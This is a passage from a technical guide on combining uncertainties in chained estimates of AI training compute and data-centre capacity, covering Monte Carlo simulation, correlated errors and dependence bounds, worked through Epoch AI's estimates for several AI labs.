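The difference between the mean and the median matters much more as estimates become more uncertain. An estimate with Epoch AI's Likely label, at ×/÷ 10, has a mean 2.7 times its median. For a Speculative estimate, at ×/÷ 31, the ratio is about 9, and the true value has an 85% chance of being below the mean. The mean then depends almost entirely on the extreme upper tail, which is usually the part the analyst knows least about. The IPCC cautions that real data may have thinner tails than a log-normal, in which case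 a mean calculated from the formula would be too high.

### Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's estimate of the computing capacity available to Anthropic at the end of 2025 is a good test of the rule, because Epoch AI published the ranges of the inputs as well as the simulated result. The last step of the estimate multiplies IT power by H100e per megawatt.

The 90% interval for power is 1.0 to 1.9 GW, so the interval factor is √1.9 = 1.38. For H100e per megawatt it is 747 to 1,019, a factor of 1.17. There is no need to convert these to log-spreads first, because the 1.645 cancels out and the logarithms of the factors combine in the same way:

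ln k = √((ln 1.38)² + (ln 1.17)²) = √(0.321² + 0.155²) = 0.357

This gives k = 1.43. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are 1,378 MW and 872 H100e per MW, and their product is 1.20 million H100e. Dividing and multiplying this product by 1.43 gives an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws many random values for each input, produced the same interval.

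The same check works for two other companies in Epoch AI's model, where the errors are larger. For both, the second input is the share of the parent company's operating chips that goes to its AI lab.

| Estimate | Factors of the two inputs | Combined by hand | Simulated 90% interval | Factor of the simulated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.38 and 1.17 | 1.43 | 842,000–1.72 million H100e | 1.43 |
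| Google DeepMind, end of 2024 | 1.41 and 1.74 | 1.92 | 214,000–775,000 H100e | 1.90 |
| Meta's AI lab, chips owned by Meta, end of 2025 | 1.32 and 1.57 | 1.70 | 531,000–1.52 million H100e | 1.69 |

Epoch AI cuts Meta's distribution off at 90%, and the simple rule still gives almost the same width, which suggests that the rule also works for the illustrative site's share.

The Anthropic estimate's figure for H100e per megawatt needs a different rule because it is a weighted average across several types of rented chip, and a weighted average is a sum. For sums, the IPCC's guidelines combine errors in absolute units, not percentages. About half of the power goes to Trainium2, an Amazon-designed chip that provides fewer H100e per megawatt than the rest of the fleet. At the median, Trainium2 contributes about 396 ± 68 H100e to each megawatt, and the other chips contribute 469 ± 105. Uncertainty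 about how the power is divided between them adds another ± 38. The square root of the sum of the squared errors is 130, or 15% of the total of 865. This is smaller than the percentage error of either group of chips because their errors partly offset each other, and it is close to Epoch AI's factor of 1.17. Even raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the final estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

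This agreement confirms the arithmetic, but not the input ranges or the assumption that power and efficiency are independent, because Epoch AI's simulation uses the same ranges and makes the same assumption. The power figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity in 2025. According to Quartz (2026), the memo argued that OpenAI had a structural advantage and described Anthropic as short of compute, when both companies were preparing to go public. Epoch AI calls the number potentially biased and gives it a wider range than OpenAI's figure for its own capacity.

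Some outside evidence supports the Trainium2 part. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using more than one million of these chips. Epoch AI's median inputs imply about 820,000 at the end of 2025, which is plausible if Amazon kept adding chips in between. The other half of the fleet has no comparable check.

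## When is simulation needed, and how is it done?

The square-root rule matched Epoch AI's simulated intervals because each of those estimates was essentially a product of two roughly log-normal inputs. Simulation is easier for the many estimates with a more complicated structure. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The analyst then reads the interval off the collected results.

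### What the hand formula cannot handle

Logarithms turn products into sums, but they don't simplify a sum, and real estimates often contain sums. To estimate Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI adds up two kinds of chips that Google owns, multiplies by the proportion in operation, and multiplies again by DeepMind's share, which is itself a sum:

DeepMind's share = cloud share × DeepMind's part of the cloud + (1 − cloud share) × DeepMind's part of the rest

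The cloud share is the proportion of Google's computing that goes to its cloud business. With Epoch AI's median inputs, DeepMind's share is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46. An analyst could combine these errors in stages by hand, but the cloud share affects both terms of the sum, in opposite directions, so it isn't safe to treat them as independent. A simulation avoids this problem by using the same random cloud share in both terms. Epoch AI gets a median of 1.58 million H100e and a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

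Either-or uncertainty is even harder to handle. Epoch AI thinks there is a 25% chance that Meta had no rented cloud capacity running at the end of 2025, so the estimate has to allow for zero, which has no logarithm. Epoch AI also gives a one-third probability that any of a second group of chips at Colossus 2, an xAI (now SpaceXAI) site, was already running on December 31. In the other two thirds of the draws, the two Colossus sites have exactly 554,000 H100e. The median and the bottom of the 90% interval are therefore both 554,000, while the top is 714,000, and no interval factor can describe such a range.

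Other inputs have a hard limit. Suppose satellite images show that the illustrative site opened 150 days before the developer released its model. The training run then can't have lasted more than 150 days, but a log-normal distribution for duration with a median of 100 days and a factor of 1.7 exceeds that in about one draw in ten. Utilization also can't exceed 100%, but a log-normal with a median of 30% and a factor of 1.5 does so in less than one in a million draws, so the analyst can ignore that limit.

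The limit matters most for the share of the site. When the median is 50% and the factor is 2, the share exceeds 100% in 5% of draws. Those draws average about 121%, and the largest of 100,000 draws would probably be around 300%. Analysts commonly either clip the excess draws, replacing every value above 100% with exactly 100%, or discard them and draw again.

| Treatment of shares above 100% | Median training compute | 90% interval |
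|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 4.8e26 FLOP | 1.6e26 to 1.43e27 FLOP |
| Clip to 100% | 4.8e26 FLOP | 1.6e26 to 1.37e27 FLOP |
| Draw again | 4.7e26 FLOP | 1.6e26 to 1.29e27 FLOP |

Clipping lowers the upper end by 4% and redrawing by 10%. Both effects are small because very high results usually come from several high inputs together, and the share is only one of them.

Clipping gives a 5% probability to the developer using exactly the whole site, which is realistic because some developers build a site for one purpose and use all of it. Redrawing spreads that 5% over all the smaller shares, which lowers the median share to 49%. Clipping seems the better choice for this input. It would be the worse choice for the duration of the run, because there is no reason to expect a run to begin on the day the building opens.

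### The procedure

JCGM has published a supplement to the GUM on Monte Carlo methods. Adapted to a chained estimate, its procedure is:

1. Write down the formula and list every uncertain input.
2. Turn each 90% interval into a distribution. For a log-normal, the median is √(low × high) and the log-spread is ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29, where 3.29 is twice 1.645.
3. Draw one random value from each distribution and apply any cut-offs.
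4. Put the values into the formula and save the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. Sort the saved results and read off the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

If the analyst knows only an input's lower and upper limits, JCGM recommends a flat distribution between them. Inputs whose errors share a cause need a joint distribution in step 2, so that the computer draws them together.

The whole simulation for the illustrative site fits into a few lines, where `normal(0, s)` is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of `s`.

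```
repeat 100,000 times:
    power   = 200  * exp(normal(0, 0.263))   # MW
    density = 945  * exp(normal(0, 0.136))   # H100e per MW
    share   = 0.5  * exp(normal(0, 0.421))
    share   = min(share, 1)                  # clip to the whole site
    days    = 100  * exp(normal(0, 0.323))
    util    = 0.30 * exp(normal(0, 0.247))
    save power * density * 1.979e15 * share * days * 86400 * util

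sort the saved results
print results number 5,000, 50,000 and 95,000
```

Without the line that clips the share, this program gives the same answer as the hand formula, apart from a little random noise. JCGM suggests running both methods when in doubt and comparing the ends of the two intervals. If the ends agree closely enough for the purpose, the analyst can keep using the hand formula for similar problems. At the illustrative site, the upper ends differ by 4% and the lower ends hardly differ at all, so the hand formula is good enough.

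Step 6 requires choosing which range to report, because the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is only one of many that contain 90% of the results. JCGM also describes the shortest such range, which sits lower for a right-skewed distribution. In the unclipped version of the illustrative site, the shortest 90% interval runs from 8.7e25 to 1.14e27 FLOP. It starts below California's threshold of 1e26, while the usual interval from the same draws starts well above it. The central value also needs a definition. JCGM uses the mean of the draws, whereas Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses the median, together with the 5th and 95th percentiles.

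### How many draws are enough?

Two runs of the same simulation give slightly different answers because the draws are random. This sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

There is a simple formula for the sampling error of a percentile. Analytica's *Selecting the Sample Size*, part of the documentation for a commercial modeling program, starts from the position of each result in the sorted list. With m draws, the true value of percentile p (written as a fraction) has about a 95% chance of lying between the results at positions

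mp − 2√(mp(1 − p)) and mp + 2√(mp(1 − p))

For the 95th percentile and 10,000 draws, the square root is 21.8, so the positions are about 9,456 and 9,544. The formula holds for any distribution, but the distance between the results at those two positions depends on the distribution's shape. The last column of the table gives this distance for the illustrative site, again without clipping.

| Draws | Positions around the 95th percentile | Likely error in the upper end |
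|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 936 to 964 | −8% to +10% |
| 10,000 | 9,456 to 9,544 | ±3% |
| 100,000 | 94,862 to 95,138 | ±0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 949,564 to 950,436 | ±0.3% |

For a log-normal result, the sampling error of the median is about 60% of the error at the 95th percentile, because more draws fall near the median than near the 95th percentile.

JCGM's rule of thumb is to make at least 10,000 ÷ (1 − coverage) draws, which is 100,000 for a 90% interval. JCGM also says a million draws will often give the length of a 95% interval correct to one or two significant digits. For a simple formula, a million draws took only a few seconds on a personal computer in 2008, so making fewer saves little time.

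JCGM also describes a procedure for deciding how many draws to make while the simulation is running. The computer makes a batch of 10,000 draws, records the mean, the standard deviation and both ends of the interval, and makes another batch. It stops when the averages of these four numbers across batches are stable to within a chosen tolerance. An analyst who doesn't want to program this can run the simulation a few times with different random numbers and see which digits change.

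Beyond about 10,000 draws, sampling error for the illustrative site is smaller than the effect of the analyst's judgment calls, which more draws can't reduce. For example, the interval factor for duration is 1.7, but 2 would be equally defensible and would raise the upper end by 9%.

### OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's computing capacity has most of the features that are hard to handle with the hand formula. It starts from figures that OpenAI's chief financial officer published in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026): 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Friar did not say whether these figures were for IT power or the power of whole facilities.

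| Input | Distribution | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | Fixed | 1,900 MW | None |
| Rounding | Triangular | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| IT or facility power | 90/10 mixture | 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of the figure | Log-normal | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Deployment lag | Log-normal | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| Overhead outside the servers | Log-normal | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |

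OpenAI appears to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so the true figure could be up to 50 MW higher or lower. Epoch AI modeled this rounding error with a triangular distribution that peaks at zero, because it considers the extremes less likely. A flat distribution would arguably be more natural for rounding, but it would widen the 90% range only from ±34 to ±45 MW, which makes almost no difference to a figure of 1,900 MW.

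**IT or facility power.** In each draw, the model treats the figure as IT power with a probability of 90% and multiplies it by a number close to 1. Otherwise, it treats the figure as facility power and divides it by an overhead of 1.1 to 1.7 for cooling and other losses. Epoch AI favors the first case because technology companies more commonly quote IT power, and because the second case gives a surprisingly low total of just over one million H100e. It is sensible to judge an input partly by whether the output looks plausible, but doing so makes the result less independent of what Epoch AI already expected.

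**Accuracy.** OpenAI's internal number could itself be wrong. The range leans upward, allowing for a true value 20% higher but only 10% lower.

Together, these inputs give a median IT power of 1,950 MW. To convert power into chip counts, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales.

Deployment lag affects how many of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were from Nvidia's more efficient Blackwell generation, which went on sale around the end of 2024.

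Each chip needs a known amount of server power, from 812.5 watts for an A100 to 1,944 watts for a GB300. The model multiplies this by the overhead, so a higher overhead means fewer chips per megawatt.

Adding up the chips gives a median of 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI prefers this model to an alternative that is based on OpenAI's cloud spending and needs more assumptions. The median is equivalent to about 890 H100e per megawatt. This is lower than the 945 at the illustrative site, partly because the average used to calculate the 945 excludes OpenAI's older A100s.

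The interval extends further below the median (a factor of 1.39) than above it (a factor of 1.26), mainly because of the 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power. The effect is clearest before the conversion to chips. If OpenAI had certainly meant IT power, Epoch AI's other inputs would give an interval of about 1,690 to 2,300 MW. Including the 10% chance reduces the lower end by about 250 MW, to 1,441 MW, and barely changes the upper end, which becomes 2,291 MW.

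In the facility-power case, the median IT power is about 1,444 MW, far below nearly all the draws from the other case. Because the facility-power case has a 10% chance, its lower half makes up almost exactly the lowest 5% of all draws, and the 5th percentile falls at its median. The 5th percentile is therefore sensitive to the 10% figure, which is a judgment. It would be about 1,600 MW with a 5% chance of facility power and about 1,300 MW with a 20% chance.

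An analyst who ignored the mixture and treated the range of 0.73 to 1.05 as a log-normal would get 1,370 to 2,180 MW from the hand formula, with a median of 1,730 MW. The width of this interval, a factor of 1.26 either side of the median, is about right. But its center is 220 MW too low, because the midpoint of the 0.73 to 1.05 range lies between the two cases, where relatively few draws fall.

### A product of point estimates

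Simulation can give a very different answer from point estimates when the question is about the chance of an extreme outcome. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) used it to study why we see no sign of other civilizations in our galaxy. In the paper's simplified example, the chance of intelligent life arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an expected 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars. The probability of finding none would then be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which makes the absence of visible civilizations seem paradoxical. But when the nine factors were drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The expected number is still 100, but the median is about 9. In the paper's fuller model,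 with ranges based on scientific uncertainty about each step, the mean is 27 million civilizations and the median is 0.32.

The uncertainty about an AI training run is tiny by comparison, but a single number can mislead in the same way. If a law set a limit at 1e27 FLOP, the developer at the illustrative site would have used about half the allowed compute, based on the point estimate of 4.8e26. In the simulation, the run has about a 13% chance of having exceeded the limit.

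### What simulation cannot repair

The formula and the input distributions determine the distribution of the result, and the draws only approximate it. JCGM therefore holds the person who formulates the model responsible for the quality of the results. If an analyst applied the illustrative site's 945 H100e per megawatt to Huawei's Horinger campus, a million draws would produce a very stable interval around the wrong value.

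Leaving a step out of the model has a similar effect. Epoch AI isn't sure whether OpenAI's power figures include the capacity Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, though it thinks they probably don't. That capacity could be as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own. Whether to count it depends on what "OpenAI's compute" means, and the model has no input for it, so the interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e doesn't cover the difference. The formula for the illustrative site also leaves out the possibility that the developer linked the building to a second one. If the second building were the same size and the developer used the same share of both, the run would be twice as large in every draw.

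The formula can also be wrong even if it includes every relevant quantity. Epoch AI's models for Google and Meta subtract chips that the companies have bought but not yet installed, using a single lag for all chips in each draw. Epoch AI points out that this can go wrong when lags vary between chips, and gives a deliberately extreme example in which two thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest are installed almost immediately. Suppose total sales have grown from one million to three million chips over the past year. All of the million older chips are running, as are a third of the two million newer ones, for a total of about 1.67 million. A model with a one-year lag for every chip would count only one million. Widening the range of possible lags would widen the interval, but it would not correct the assumption that all chips wait equally long.

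Leaving sources of uncertainty out of a simulation narrows its interval, so a narrow interval can be a sign of a limited model. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) estimated emissions from the electricity used by AI data centers worldwide in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. For 2024 they got 20.4 million tonnes, with a 90% range of 19.3 to 21.0 from 5,000 draws. That is an interval factor of 1.04 for the whole world, compared with 1.54 for the power of a single building in the illustrative case.

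Some of this precision is genuine, because independent errors at many sites partly cancel in a total. But Xie and colleagues also held several things fixed, including directly observed power figures and the emissions per unit of electricity, and they considered separately which sites count as AI data centers. For 2030 they project 68.7 million tonnes under current policies, with a range of 60.8 to 73.9. They acknowledge that this range excludes the disagreement between the three energy and climate models behind the projection, and they label their ranges "parameter-side". With a faster shift to clean electricity, they project 48.3 million tonnes for 2030, far below the range for current policies.

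## What happens when errors share a cause?

The illustrative site's interval of ×/÷ 2.9 relies on independent errors partly canceling. Errors with a shared cause don't cancel this way, because they push several inputs, or the estimates for several sites, in the same direction. Neither the square-root rule nor the short simulation program accounts for shared errors.

### The formula with correlations

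The correlation between two errors, written ρ, ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if an error in one input always comes with a proportional error in the same direction in the other, −1 if the proportional error is always in the opposite direction, and 0 if neither tendency exists.

When two errors d₁ and d₂ are independent, the term 2d₁d₂ in the square of their sum averages zero. When they are correlated, it averages 2ρσ₁σ₂. Including this term for every pair of inputs, along with the exponents, gives the general formula for the log-spread of the result:

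**σ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ**

The double sum pairs each input with every input, including itself. An input's correlation with itself is 1, so the self-pairs reproduce the old rule, and the other pairs add the effect of correlation. JCGM gives the equivalent formula for relative errors.

The signs of the exponents now affect the uncertainty of the result, which they didn't under the old rule. If an estimate multiplies by one input and divides by another, a positive correlation between their errors makes the result more precise.

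The five inputs of the illustrative site all have an exponent of 1. If every pair also has the same correlation, the formula shortens to:

σ² = (1 − ρ)Σσᵢ² + ρ(Σσᵢ)²

The squared log-spreads sum to 0.430. The log-spreads themselves sum to 1.39, and the square of that is 1.93.

| Correlation of every pair | Log-spread (σ) | Interval factor (×/÷) | 90% interval for training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
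| 0 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 1.6e26 to 1.4e27 FLOP |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 3.5 | 1.4e26 to 1.7e27 FLOP |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 6.0 | 8.1e25 to 2.9e27 FLOP |
| 1 | 1.39 | 9.8 | 4.9e25 to 4.8e27 FLOP |

With full correlation, the factor is 9.8, so multiplying all five upper bounds is exactly right if all the errors rise and fall together.

Even weak correlations noticeably affect the result because five inputs form ten pairs. An average correlation of about 0.33 is enough to lower the bottom of the interval to California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP.

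The pairs are unlikely to all have the same correlation, though. Power and chip density come from cooling equipment and data sheets, while the other three inputs are mostly judgment. If share, duration and utilization correlate with each other at 0.5 and everything else is independent, the factor is 4.2, and the interval runs from 1.2e26 to 2.0e27 FLOP. This probably describes the site better than ×/÷ 2.9.

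### Where shared errors come from

Those three inputs are likely to be correlated, partly because the same person guesses all of them. An analyst who imagines a developer in a hurry and staking everything on one big model will tend to assume a high share of the site, a long run and well-tuned software. If that picture is wrong, all three numbers are too high.

Epoch AI allows for shared errors in its estimate for Google DeepMind, which relies on guesses for DeepMind's share of Google's cloud computing (20–60%) and its share of the rest (40–80%). The model draws the two with a correlation of 0.5 and gets an overall share of 32–67%. Independent draws would give about 34–63% and reduce the final estimate's uncertainty factor from 1.59 to about 1.51. The correlation of 0.5 is presumably also a guess, but a more plausible one than zero.

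A standard figure can spread an error across many sites. To estimate the power of GPU clusters, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 1.82, the ratio for an H100 server. Its own figures for the newer GB200 servers imply a ratio of about 1.5. An analyst who used 1.82 for a list of GB200 clusters would overestimate the power of each by about a fifth, and adding more GB200 clusters to the list wouldn't reduce the percentage error in the total.

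Borrowed inputs can also cause shared errors. Epoch AI's model of Anthropic takes its Nvidia server power, overhead and chip mix from the model of OpenAI, so a mistake in those inputs would affect the estimates for both companies.

A misread definition has a similar effect. If OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts for 2025 refers to whole facilities rather than IT power, the figures for 2023 and 2024 almost certainly do too. All three estimates of IT power would then be too high, probably by a similar factor.

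Sometimes the shared cause is a real-world event. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months after cloud companies had received the servers. Anyone estimating working chips from sales at that time, and assuming a normal installation delay, would have overestimated the number at many companies at once.

Deliberate concealment is the most worrying cause because it biases several signals in the direction that suits the developer. Suppose the owner of the illustrative site moves some cooling indoors, tells reporters that most of the building serves customers, and hides when the training run began. If power, share and duration each look 30% lower than they are, the estimate is 0.7³ = 0.34 of the true value. The true value is then 2.9 times the estimate, at the upper end of the interval for independent errors, even though no single signal is far off.

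A correlation coefficient describes this risk poorly. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of such concealment. This raises the chance that the true value is more than 2.9 times the estimate from 5% to about 9.5%, even though it produces correlations of only about 0.1 between the three inputs. In a bell-curve model with the same correlations, that chance would be only 6–7%, and the chance that the true value is far below the estimate would also rise, which concealment doesn't cause. Simulating concealment as either present or absent is better, and Epoch AI used the same either-or approach for the two possible meanings of OpenAI's power figure.

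### Totals over many sites

JCGM gives an example of a shared error in a sum. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same reference resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, and then connects them in series. The square-root rule would put the total's uncertainty at 0.32 ohms, but the correct figure is 1 ohm, because if the reference is wrong, all ten resistors are wrong in the same direction.

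The same applies when adding up capacity estimates for data centers. Suppose ten sites have equal medians, each with an interval factor of 1.5. If their errors are independent, the factor for the total is only about 1.14, because a site with more capacity than expected tends to offset one with less. If the errors are fully shared, the factor for the total is still 1.5.

The formula for partial correlation, with r as the relative standard deviation of one site, is:

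(relative variance of the total) = r² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

As the number of sites n grows, 1/n shrinks towards zero, but the part with ρ remains.

| Correlation between sites | Factor for 10 sites (×/÷) | Factor for 100 sites (×/÷) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a correlation of 0.5, ninety more sites make almost no difference. Finding out whether the shared assumption is true would help much more.

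In a sum, a shared error only keeps the inputs' errors from averaging out, but in a product it makes the result much more uncertain than any of the inputs. For example, multiplying ten inputs that are each uncertain by ×/÷ 1.5 gives a result uncertain by ×/÷ 3.6 if their errors are independent and ×/÷ 58 if they are fully correlated.

Epoch AI's data center hub covers 96 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. If all 96 were the same size and each had the illustrative site's power error of ×/÷ 1.54, the total would be between 14.4 and 15.8 GW with independent errors, and between 9.8 and 23.3 GW with fully shared errors. The actual range is probably wider than the first and narrower than the second. Epoch AI applies the same models to many sites, which creates shared errors, but it also uses permits and company statements, whose mistakes are more likely to differ from site to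 site.

JCGM's remedy is to make the common cause a separate input. In the resistor example, the analyst would list the reference resistor's error once and apply it to all ten resistors. For data centers, the analyst would give the cooling model a single correction factor, draw its value once per simulated world, and multiply every site's power by it. The remaining errors are specific to each site, so the analyst can treat them as independent.

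### Ratios between sites

The same shared error that spoils a total can improve a comparison. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much more compute went into a training run at one site than at another, and each estimate has a factor of 2.9. Dividing one by the other gives the second site an exponent of −1, so the correlation term is negative. For two estimates with the same factor k:

k of the ratio = k^√(2(1 − ρ))

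If the errors are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 4.6, which is worse than either estimate alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is exactly as uncertain as the estimate for a single site. At 0.8, it is uncertain by a factor of only 2.0.

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible. Share, duration and utilization account for about 80% of the variance at the illustrative site. If one developer runs both sites in much the same way, the analyst's guesses about these three inputs will be wrong by about the same factor at both. These errors cancel in the ratio, leaving only the separate errors in power and chip density. The comparison loses this advantage if, for example, one site trains models and the other serves customers.

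Growth over time is also a ratio, so errors shared by both years partly cancel. The news site The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI gives each figure an uncertainty factor of 1.2, partly because it is unclear what the reported spending includes, and samples the two with a correlation of 0.5. The 2.7-fold growth therefore also has an uncertainty factor of 1.2, compared with 1.29 if the errors were independent. Similarly, OpenAI's reported growth from 0.6 to 1.9 GW would hardly change if both figures mixed up IT and facility power in the same way.

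### When the total is known

Knowing a total creates negative correlations between the errors in estimates of its parts. Suppose a utility confirms that two neighboring data centers have 400 MW of IT power between them, and an analyst guesses 200 MW for each. If one guess is too high, the other is too low by the same amount, so the errors have a correlation of −1. They cancel in the sum, even though the estimate for each site may be quite uncertain.

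With more sites, each pair is less strongly correlated. If n equally uncertain sites have a known total and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation must be −1/(n − 1), or about −0.11 for ten sites. This is also the lowest correlation that all the pairs can share. Five inputs can't all correlate with one another at −0.5, for example, because the formula would give a negative variance.

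The sign of the correlation between errors can matter a lot when estimating Google's total chips. Epoch AI estimates Google's Nvidia chips and its own TPU chips separately, draws the two independently, and adds them up, which it acknowledges is a simplification. The errors could be positively correlated if the estimate of Google's overall purchases is wrong, or negatively correlated if Google buys fewer Nvidia chips when it gets more TPUs. Applying the two extremes of correlation to Epoch AI's published ranges gives the following totals.

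| Relation between the two errors | 90% interval for Google's total | Interval factor (×/÷) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 4.65 to 5.50 million H100e | 1.09 |
| Independent | 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e | 1.17 |
| Fully shared | 4.02 to 6.13 million H100e | 1.23 |

In a chained estimate, a product that stays roughly fixed has the same effect as a known total. A developer that has planned a training run of a certain size can use more chips for less time, or fewer for longer. If this gives share and duration a correlation of −0.5 at the illustrative site, the factor for training compute falls from 2.9 to 2.4. But the analyst needs some evidence that the size was fixed, because a developer with a bigger budget might well use more chips and train for longer, which would make the correlation positive.

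### Simulating correlated errors

The simplest way to draw correlated errors is a common shock, a random number that the program draws once and uses for every input. Epoch AI's model of chip smuggling also has one. For the illustrative site, the core of the program becomes:

```
shock = normal(0, 1)                   # one per simulated world
for each input:
    own   = normal(0, 1)               # one per input
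    z     = sqrt(rho) * shock + sqrt(1 - rho) * own
    value = median * exp(sigma * z)
```

`rho` sets how strongly the inputs are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (perfectly correlated). At 0.5, the program reproduces the factor of 6.0, apart from random noise and any clipping of the share.

A single common shock gives every pair of errors the same correlation. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling*, a 2004 guide to risk analysis by Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues for Sandia National Laboratories, describes a more general method that builds each correlated number as a weighted sum of several independent ones. One of its tests adds two normally distributed numbers with variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The sum should have a variance of 7, compared with 5 if the numbers were independent, and a simulation with 1,000 draws gave 7.12.

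The correlations in such a model must be compatible. If power correlates with share at 0.9, and share with duration at 0.9, then power and duration must correlate at 0.62 or more. Correlations measured together in one data set always satisfy such conditions, but numbers that an analyst makes up or collects from different studies may not. Ferson and colleagues warn that many simulation programs don't check for this.

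Weighted sums work directly for log-normal inputs, because the logarithms of those inputs follow bell curves. For other distributions, analysts often specify a rank correlation, which compares the values' positions in sorted order and ignores the distances between them. In one example from Ferson and colleagues, two quantities always rise together but along a sharp curve, so their rank correlation is 1 while their ordinary correlation is 0.655.

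To give any set of distributions a chosen rank correlation, the program needs three steps:

1. Draw correlated numbers from a bell curve. For a rank correlation of ρ, the ordinary correlation has to be 2 sin(πρ/6), so 0.8 becomes 0.8135.
2. Convert each number to its percentile on the bell curve.
3. Look up the value at that percentile in the distribution of the input.

The middle step separates the link between the inputs, called a copula, from the shapes of their distributions. The procedure above uses the normal copula. Other copulas can have the same correlation but make joint extremes more or less likely, so the choice matters most in the tails, where a violation of a limit would occur.

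Where possible, it is better to model the cause of the dependence than to invent a correlation. For instance, if algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale, the program can calculate algorithmic efficiency from training compute in each draw. This takes more knowledge, and Ferson and colleagues caution that the effort can become unmanageable.

### When the dependence is unknown

Often the analyst does not know how the errors are related. Ferson and colleagues argue that the analyst should then assume nothing about the relationship by default, and that assuming independence without a good reason is "wishful thinking". The analyst can still calculate limits that hold for every kind of dependence.

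If two inputs each have a 5% chance of exceeding their upper bounds, the chance that both do is 0.25% if they are independent, but it could be anything from 0 to 5% if they are not. These limits are called Fréchet bounds. In an engineering example from Ferson and colleagues, the usual calculation gives a 3.5 in 100,000 chance that a pressure tank bursts each time it is used. Without any assumption about how the component failures are related, the chance is between 3 and 14 in 100,000.

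Makarov bounds do the same for the whole distribution of a sum. They also work for a product, because taking logarithms turns it into a sum. The table applies them to a product of two log-normal inputs, each with a factor of 2. All values are multiples of the product of the medians.

| Dependence | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.38 | 2.67 |
| Fully correlated | 0.25 | 4.0 |
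| Unknown | 0.19 to 1.05 | 0.95 to 5.2 |

The product's 95th percentile can be higher than under full correlation. This happens if both inputs are always in their top 5% at the same time, but in reverse order within it, so that the most extreme values of one are paired with the least extreme values of the other. The lowest product in this group occurs when both inputs are at their 97.5th percentile, which is 2.28 times the median. The top 5% of products therefore starts at 2.28 × 2.28 = 5.2, compared with 2 × 2 = 4 under full correlation.

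The last row of the table describes part of a probability box, or p-box, which is a pair of curves that enclose every distribution the result could have. The width of the box here comes entirely from not knowing how the two inputs depend on each other, since their individual distributions are exact.

With all five inputs of the illustrative site, the range can therefore also be wider than the ×/÷ 9.8 that full correlation gives. On the log scale, the 95th percentile of the result can't exceed the average of its highest 5% of values, and that average can't exceed the sum of the same averages for the individual inputs. This caps the 95th percentile at about 17.5 times the median, or 8.5e27 FLOP. By the same argument, the 5th percentile is at least 2.8e25 FLOP.

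Limits this wide are safe but not very useful, because they allow for arrangements like the reversed top 5%, which no plausible mistake or deception would produce. Measuring the correlation can still leave them wide. Ferson and colleagues consider two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25, with a correlation of zero. The chance that their sum is below 14 could be anywhere from 0 to about 40%, depending on how the two numbers are related. For a chained estimate, trying several plausible correlations, with concealment as a separate case, is usually more informative than calculating the full limits.

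An input's dependence on the others does not affect the bounds in one case, when the analyst knows only the input's range and not which values in it are more likely. Suppose the share of the illustrative site is certainly between 0.25 and 1, and the other four inputs are independent of each other. Calculating the 5th percentile with a share of 0.25 and the 95th with a share of 1 gives limits of 1.1e26 and 2.2e27 FLOP. These are wider than the original interval of 1.6e26 to 1.4e27, but they hold however the share is related to power, chip density, duration and utilization.

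## Which step contributes most of the spread?

An outsider with limited time has to decide which input to investigate first. If the errors are independent, their variances add on the log scale, so an input's contribution is its share of the total log-variance:

**contribution of input i = aᵢ²σᵢ² ÷ σ²**

At the illustrative site every exponent is 1, so the share of the site contributes 0.178 ÷ 0.430 = 41%. The table gives the full error budget for training compute. Its last two columns show how the interval factor for training compute, 2.94 before rounding, would change if the analyst halved one input's log-spread or learned its exact value. Halving an input's log-spread means taking the square root of its interval factor, so ×/÷ 2 becomes ×/÷ 1.41.

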